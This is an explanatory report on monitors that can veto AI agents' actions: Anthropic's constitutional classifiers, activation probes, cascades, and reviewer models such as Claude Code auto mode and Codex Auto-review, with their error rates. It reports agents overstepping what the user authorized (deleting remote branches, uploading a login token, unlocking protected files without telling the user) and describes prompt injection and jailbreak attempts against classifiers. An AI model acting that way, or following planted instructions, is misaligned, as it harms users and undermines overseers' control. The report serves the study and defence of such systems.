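# Monitors That Can Block an AI Model's Actions Before They Are Carried Out

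## What it means to block an action before it happens

A veto monitor is a component of an AI system that judges the AI model's proposed actions and can block them before they take effect. The need for one is clearest with agents, which are language models that repeatedly call a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, read the result and choose the next call. An agent with the right permissions can delete files, send data elsewhere or change settings on machines that other people rely on, and developers cannot yet guarantee that it will always act as they intend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes monitors that block an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to overseeing agents. The monitor is now commonly a language model too.

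### One turn of an agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote branches with their team on a server. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them. The request is vague, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches, but the deletion is irreversible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes one monitor for a coding agent, includes this case among several adapted from the company's log of incidents.

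When the model issues the command, the branches are still unchanged. A model produces only text, and a tool call is text in a set format that ordinary software around the model reads and runs. With a veto monitor in place, the software passes the monitor some view of the command, waits for a verdict, and runs the command only if the monitor approves it.

The monitor's verdict depends heavily on what it can see. From the command alone, it can detect that remote branches are about to be deleted, but not whether anyone asked for that. If it also receives the user's message, it can check the command against the request and find that "clean up" didn't mention the server. It might also receive the agent's written reasoning, which may say that all these branches are months out of date. That could be true and useful, or it could be a rationalization that leads the monitor to the wrong verdict. Some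 monitors in use read only the agent's actions, some read its reasoning, and some read both. Others read no text and use the numbers that the network computed while it wrote the command.

If the monitor allows the deletion, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the agent reads on its next turn. If the monitor blocks it, the software can stop there, or it can redirect the agent by returning the refusal and a reason in place of the tool's result. The agent might then list the user's local branches instead, or ask which ones the user meant. The software can also ask a person to decide. But OpenAI reports that users of its coding agent, Codex, approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had given standing permission to every command that begins with "python",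 which allows almost anything a computer can do.

A monitor can also block parts of a reply to a user, because each part is a proposed action until the user sees it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to estimate, at every token (a word or fragment of a word), whether the complete reply will be harmful. Once the estimate passes a set level, the software stops the reply. Unlike a deletion, a reply takes effect gradually, so the system cannot take back what the user read before the stop.

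The software around a monitor also has to enforce its verdicts. When Sharma and colleagues were testing their system, a flaw in the software around the classifier let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the text. This made it look as if one participant had found a general way around the classifier.

### Refusal training, log review and sandboxes

Developers have other ways to keep an agent from doing damage, and a veto monitor usually works alongside them.

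Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes what the model proposes. A refusal is part of the model's own output, not a verdict from a separate component. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training methods too fragile to stop determined misuse, so they add monitoring. The branch case shows a different gap. The user's request was innocent, so the model had nothing to refuse. The problem was how the agent chose to carry it out.

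Someone reviewing logs afterwards can take hours, see what an action led to and connect events across many sessions, but any damage has already been done. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that runs from automated checks up to human responders, who aim to intervene before an incident escalates. That can limit the damage from a series of bad actions without preventing the one that triggered the alert. A veto monitor can prevent that one too, but the agent has to wait for its verdict.

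A sandbox restricts what any command can reach, whatever its purpose. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default with no network access, and the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace. These limits would block an attempt to delete remote branches, but they would also block an attempt to upload finished work that the user had asked for. Codex can request permission to go beyond the limits, and in one mode OpenAI sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. This agent acts as a veto monitor and reviews only these requests, while routine work proceeds inside the sandbox.

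### Three meanings of "internal"

Discussions of these systems often turn on whether a monitor is "internal" to the model, and people mean quite different things by the word.

Sometimes people mean that the monitor is part of the same product as the model. A person chatting with Claude uses the model and its safety classifiers as a single service. But an external classifier, a separate model that reads text and returns a verdict on it, has its own parameters and has access only to what the system passes to it.

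A probe is internal in a more literal sense, because it uses the same computation that produced the proposed action. It is a small classifier trained on another model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues test, the probe multiplies the activations at each token by a set of learned weights and averages the results into one score. The probe is still a separate component that the developer trains and switches on, and the monitored model does not decide the result.

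Finally, in self-critique, the model judges its own proposed action. After proposing to delete the remote branches, the model gets another prompt and answers in text whether the deletion is acceptable. The same parameters produce both the proposal and the verdict, so a misunderstanding behind the proposal may also affect the verdict.

These differences limit what any experiment can establish. Evidence that models are lenient when judging their own work is relevant to self-critique but has little bearing on probes, and a probe's failure on long documents is not evidence against asking the model. Company documents also use "internal" in another sense. OpenAI's "internal monitoring system" is internal because it monitors the company's own traffic, regardless of the kind of monitor used.

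### How often a monitor is wrong

Most monitors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Kramár and colleagues write this as a function that equals 1 when the score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. If the branch deletion scores 0.7, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and one with a threshold of 0.8 allows it.

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its recall is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. Developers often choose an acceptable false-positive rate first and set the threshold to match. For one comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026)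 set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of a public collection of chat conversations, then compared how well the systems withstood attack.

Researchers also summarize performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil interpreted the area for medical tests as the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a monitor, it is the chance that a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

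A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If 1% of harmless actions score above every harmful action and the other 99% score below every harmful action, the AUROC is 0.99. But if the operator can tolerate blocking only 0.5% of harmless actions, the threshold has to be set above the scores of all the harmful actions, so the monitor blocks none of them.

How common harmful actions are matters a great deal in practice, but none of these measures depends on it. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% judges one million actions.

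| | 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful | 1 in 100 actions is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 | 9,000 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | under 2% | about 65% |

The monitor is the same in both columns. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most blocks are mistaken. In the rare-harm case, raising recall to 100% would increase the share of correct blocks only to about 2%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would increase it to about 15%.

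Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

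How much that worry applies to veto monitors depends on what happens after a block. If every block in the rare-harm column went to a person, that person would see about 55 mistaken blocks for each correct one and would probably start approving everything. If the refusal goes back to the agent, a mistaken block may only mean that the agent has to try again, as Anthropic points out. If a mistaken block ends the session, many long tasks would be cut short. Assuming independent errors, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions under this monitor has about a 63% chance of at least one false block.

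One common remedy is a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on fast hardware for language models, finds this pattern in the screening that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described. Kramár and colleagues give their version two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one as harmful, and sends the rest to a full language model to decide. Because a flag at the first stage need not lead to a refusal, that stage can be set to flag requests on weaker evidence. Cunningham and colleagues tuned one system so that about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

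The arithmetic above explains much of the appeal. If the invented monitor became a first stage, the second would receive about 5,090 actions, nearly 2% of them harmful, instead of a million actions, 0.01% of them harmful. The weakness is that a harmful action the first stage passes as safe never reaches the second.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every action before it takes effect is older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might write a hostile program. The report proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism had to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who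 can alter it can switch off the protection. The system must always invoke it, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson applied these tests to a Honeywell machine then on sale. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but this check did not apply while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor also failed the tests, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

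The first two requirements carry over to AI systems directly. An agent that can edit its monitor's settings can disable the monitor, and a list of commands that skip the check is safe only if every command on it is safe. The third is much harder to meet, because most veto monitors now in use are neural networks, and nobody can exhaustively test a neural network with billions of parameters. A short list of fixed rules can meet it, and computer scientists have since worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. But the branch case shows why developers turned to learned judgement anyway. The programmer was presumably entitled to delete remote branches, and the agent was working with the programmer's permissions, so a reference monitor would have found the action on the authorized list and allowed it. An access list can't determine whether the programmer *wanted* those branches deleted,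 because that depends on what the programmer's instruction meant.

### Five designs and three disputes

Developers have addressed this difficulty in five main ways. Some train separate classifiers to check what the model writes, while others have a separate reviewer check an agent's tool calls before they run. Some use probes on the model's activations, and some prompt the model to criticize its own proposal. Others use only fixed rules, which cannot detect intentions but let developers check exactly what the rules do.

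Supporters of these designs disagree about whether a monitor still works on actions unlike those used to train or tune it, and about how easily a user, an outside attacker or the agent itself can get a harmful action past it. They also disagree about whether self-monitoring differs from external monitoring in any way that matters for safety.

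## Separate classifiers that read what the model writes

An external classifier plays no part in writing the model's replies, and its supporters see this separation as its main strength. Retraining a model to change what it refuses is slow and may change its other behavior. With an external classifier, the developer can retrain the classifier without changing the model.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers set to block almost all biology queries, because its tests indicated that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.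 In the company's tests, the retrained classifier sent biology requests to Opus 5 about 85% less often.

Developers can also make a classifier stricter quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks, and it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

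The same separation lets a company offer one model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. But a separate classifier protects only the traffic it is switched on for. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's biology classifiers had been off for some of its contractors' traffic for 11 months.

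A classifier can also be much smaller than the model it guards, because it doesn't have to write well or be helpful. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they only prompted to do the same task. The small trained classifiers stopped more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run.

Finally, the classifier's policy is a written document that people can read and dispute. In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories of cybersecurity work that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block or allow, with examples of each, and asked for criticism. Nobody can inspect the refusal habits a model learns in training in that way. The document describes only the intended behavior, so developers still have to test whether the classifier's decisions match it.

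### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how a developer can turn such a document into a working monitor. The process begins with a "constitution", which lists forbidden and explicitly allowed categories of content in ordinary language. In the constitution that Sharma and colleagues wrote for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed categories, a classifier could learn to treat any chemistry as a warning sign.

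A language model then turns the rules into training examples. The researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of the harmful examples. The helpful-only model writes queries that cover the categories, then harmful and harmless replies to each query. Another model removes any refusals.

To add variety, the researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also have a model invent new attacks. Contractors supply harmless queries, which help keep the false-positive rate down.

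Developers outside Anthropic have adopted the approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with publicly available weights. Its developers finalize the constitution before generating any examples. For each harmful category, they also specify legitimate uses that should stay available, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. They then generate harmless prompts that share topics and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent, so the classifier has to learn more than a list of alarming words.

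Anthropic's 2025 system used two classifiers. An input classifier read the user's prompt and could block it before the model replied. An output classifier read the reply as the model wrote it, without seeing the prompt.

### Scoring a reply before it is finished

The output classifier has to act before it has processed the whole reply, but each training example has a single label for the complete text. A reply that ends with dangerous instructions may begin with a harmless introduction.

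Sharma and colleagues therefore train the classifier's running estimate, a score s_t between 0 and 1 at each token t, to match that final label. Training penalizes the gap between each score and the label, y, which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one:

loss = λ · (error in predicting the next token) + Σ_t (error between y and the prediction at token t)

The first term continues to train the classifier as a language model, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets the term's weight.

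In use, a later low score can't undo a stop. Suppose the scores for four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the reply ends at the third token. The running maximum, 0.02, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.70, describes this behavior better than the individual scores do, so the researchers wanted to train on it. But then only the highest-scoring token so far affects the learning, which can make training unstable. They therefore blend the two:

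prediction at token t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω starts at 0, so at first every token contributes separately. It rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, when the prediction fully matches how the classifier will be used.

### The 2025 results

The first test used a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

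About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a usable product.

The researchers used a sample of the participants' prompts to find out which parts of the system mattered. A model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

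Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. They treated a weapons project as a chain of steps, with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and only partial information otherwise. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This result depends heavily on the steps being independent, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. An attack that works on one question may well be more likely to work on the next.

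An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. In automated tests with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the guarded model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Wrongful refusals rose more on chemistry questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more varied rewriting of the examples.

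In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its classifier system to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four people then did, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic pointed out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers. The second point is fair, since supporters of this kind of monitor stress how quickly it can be updated, but quick updates only help if the developer notices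 the attack.

### Reading the reply beside the request

A response can look harmless on its own but harmful when read with the request that prompted it. An output classifier that never sees the request will miss such cases, and attackers exploited this gap when Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-classifier design further. The attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. The researchers were not much reassured, because the drop varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

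The request alone isn't a reliable guide to whether the response is harmful either. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which adds an output classifier to the earlier HaloGuard system, gives the example of a request for arson techniques. The request is harmful, but the response is safe if the model refuses or explains how investigators study fires. An innocent request can also draw a harmful response from an overly compliant model. HaloGuard 2.0 applies the same 46 policies to requests and responses, so an operator can compare the two verdicts and investigate disagreements.

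Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the request that prompted it. It first reads the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. As the model replies, it reads the new tokens in batches, each time in the context of the whole conversation so far. The system stores its computation on the earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess that text with each batch.

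The researchers found that their existing input classifier worked well without special training when they gave it the reply as well as the prompt. They dropped the separate output classifier, although in principle the two could work together. The new design cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now read every reply, whereas a smaller model had done so before.

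### Saving cost with a second stage

The next system reduced compute by using the cascade already mentioned, in which about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Both stages were exchange classifiers, and the second was a larger model trained from Claude Haiku 4.5.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one. It runs on every exchange, while the large one runs on a tenth of the traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first stage averages about 0.33 units and the second about 0.10, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. The whole system cost less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated large classifier alone, which ran on a newer model with more efficient software.

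The first stage accounted for most of the remaining compute, so the researchers looked there for further savings. In the final system, which they call production-grade, a probe on the guarded model's activations screens all traffic using almost no extra compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the system combines their raw scores for those cases, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

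### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack each system, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The attacks targeted eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing the key information in answers from a model without safeguards. Separate calls to a language model then checked how much of that information an attacker had obtained. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. The researchers called an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions a "high-risk vulnerability". Red-teamers tested some systems far more than others, so the researchers divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries sent.

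| System | Model guarded | Compute relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
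| Probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the evidence that robustness improved is much weaker because the counts are so small. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the last system, compared with about four expected at the first system's rate. If the two systems were equally robust and every query were an independent attempt, a result at least this favorable to the last system would still occur about one time in seven.

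The tests also differed. The four systems guarded three different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison of the first two systems much, since the earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave the red-teamers practice questions with rubrics. The practice material probably helped the red-teamers, but the effect of the new questions is hard to guess.

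The systems can also be compared by their resistance to universal jailbreaks. Against the first system, four attacks got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The red-teamers estimated that these took 27 hours on average. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none did against the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Against the cascade, nobody in the reward program matched an unguarded model's detail on all eight questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. A low count from one group of attackers may therefore partly reflect who was attacking.

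Anthropic describes the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38% in 2025. But the drop is about a third when compared with the first system in the table, a newer version of the original design, and the last system refused more traffic than the two before it. The measurements also differ, because the first three rates come from each system's first week in service, while the last comes from a month-long "shadow deployment", in which a system runs on real traffic without acting on its verdicts.

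### Low refusal rates and broad classifiers

The last system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, while screening for a narrow class of content that few people ask about. The rate would be higher if the constitution covered more content, or if the developer wanted to be more certain of catching every harmful request.

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since an attack that gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material. However, it hinders people whose legitimate work falls near the boundary. Fable 5's launch was an extreme case, in which the classifiers blocked almost all biology. Even after the August update, Anthropic did not recommend Fable 5 for professional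 biology research or drug development.

Retraining a classifier can reduce false positives without narrowing its safety margin. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable, yet the updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. The updated safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

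The company also tries to make each mistake less disruptive. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the software by default sends a blocked request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user it has switched. The block can come before the reply or partway through it. Because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, text the user never typed can also trigger a block. A user who only wanted help with a lab report may hardly notice the switch, but the weaker model is not an adequate substitute for a virologist who needs the stronger one.

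### Authorization is missing from the text

These classifiers work best when the content itself is dangerous. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful in almost anyone's hands, so a classifier can recognize them as harmful without knowing who asked. Much of what people want from AI systems can't be judged from the content alone.

Cybersecurity is already a difficult area for these classifiers. Professionals who test a company's defenses break into its systems, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine, just as criminals do. Anthropic's published categories call this work "high-risk dual use", and the company acknowledges that legitimate and criminal uses differ in who is doing the work and "under what authorization". The text of a request seldom establishes this, since anyone can claim to have permission, but vetting the user can. Anthropic therefore set Fable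 5's classifiers to block this kind of work until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

Vetting the user isn't enough when a model acts as an agent, as the branch example showed. Anthropic's log of incidents also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Neither action involved forbidden knowledge, and either could have been proper if the engineer had asked for it. Both went wrong because the model did more on its own than the user intended.

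A constitution about weapons doesn't help in such cases, and neither would a longer list of forbidden topics, because they don't record what the user authorized. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that even a classifier designed to review actions can let a risky one through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the system lacks context about its environment.

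## Separate reviewers that approve or deny an agent's tool calls

The person who gives an agent its instructions usually knows best what those instructions cover, so the simplest safeguard is to ask that person before each risky command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally did this by default. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a reviewer that takes the person's place. The reviewer is a second model call that reads the proposed action and part of the conversation, then approves or denies the action. Google has added a similar check to Chrome's browsing agent.

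### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they push back when they read closely. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

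The requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. It attributes 80 of these to users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 to requests that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds agents, adds that the model often writes the description the user reads, so a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation.

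*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for using a separate reviewer at OpenAI. The main agent is trained to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

### What each reviewer receives

Anthropic's auto mode sends its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes all of the agent's prose and all tool output. In the branch example, the classifier would receive the request to "clean up old branches", the command that listed the remote branches and the command to delete them. It would not receive the list or the agent's assurance that the branches were months out of date.

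OpenAI's Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, such as a request to open a network connection that the current limits forbid. Its reviewer is itself a Codex agent and receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request. It does not get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to look things up, but it rarely does.

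Chrome's User Alignment Critic receives the least information of these reviewers: only metadata about each proposed action, and no unfiltered web content. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes actions, and a separate critic, also built with Gemini, that checks whether each action serves the user's stated goal. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler. For important steps, such as completing a purchase or sending a message, the agent is also supposed to get the user's permission or hand the step to the user. Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

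### Why withhold information from a reviewer?

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision with a rationalization, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

Tool results carry a different risk, prompt injection, in which someone redirects an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website for "validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier can block the upload without reading the file, because the user never asked for it. Text that never reaches the classifier can't mislead it directly. Parker gives the same reason for keeping web content away from Chrome's critic.

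Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which are meant to help the user but go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to present its actions favorably. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

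Without tool results, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The classifier can't check the list because it is a tool result.

Another gap opens when an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as its "user message", so anything the first agent invented looks authorized. Auto mode checks the task at the handoff, when the classifier can still compare it with what the person asked for. It checks the second agent's actions again before the results go back to the first agent, and adds a warning if something looks wrong.

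Reviewers can also benefit from more context. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) let a model reviewing code changes read the whole repository and run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than a model given only the change. But that reviewer was looking for bugs, which often can't be recognized without the surrounding code.

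Anthropic has since given auto mode's classifier some context that doesn't rely on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier receives the repository's current status. The system also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and commands that the user has already specifically approved. It ignores broader approvals, such as blanket permission to run Python commands. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse them through version control. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

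The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty block rules, which cover four kinds of harm:

- destroying data or sending it outside the user's trusted systems
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, or searching for login credentials it wasn't given
- skipping review or changing resources that other people share

The classifier first compares an action with these rules, then with a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as required. Finally, it checks what the user authorized. It is supposed to judge an action's real effect, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program's contents. Users can add their own rules and name the systems they trust. The software now has "hard deny" rules for actions the classifier should never approve,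 even at the user's request.

Under Anthropic's instructions, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorize a fix. A user who says "cancel my job" hasn't authorized the agent to cancel whichever job has the most similar name.

The classifier decides in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the same model rereads the same material and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on tool calls from its employees and on synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

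| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks. It can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so every miss it adds is an action that the first stage had flagged correctly. These account for roughly three-fifths of the final misses on the real overeager actions.

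Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most informative figure here because the actions came from real sessions. But there were only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is small because it includes an action only if an agent attempted something dangerous in a real session and someone noticed and recorded it.

### When consent doesn't cover the action

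In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it identified a command that would overwrite shared history, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission. The user hadn't agreed to that method. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

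*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user had told an agent to go ahead with a large refactor (a reorganization of existing code). One file was read-only, and the project's instructions listed protected files. The agent correctly worked out why its edit had failed, removed the protection, made the edit and continued through five more files without telling the user. The user had approved the refactor but not the unlocking of protected files, a distinction that a reviewer would miss if it looked only for a sign of approval.

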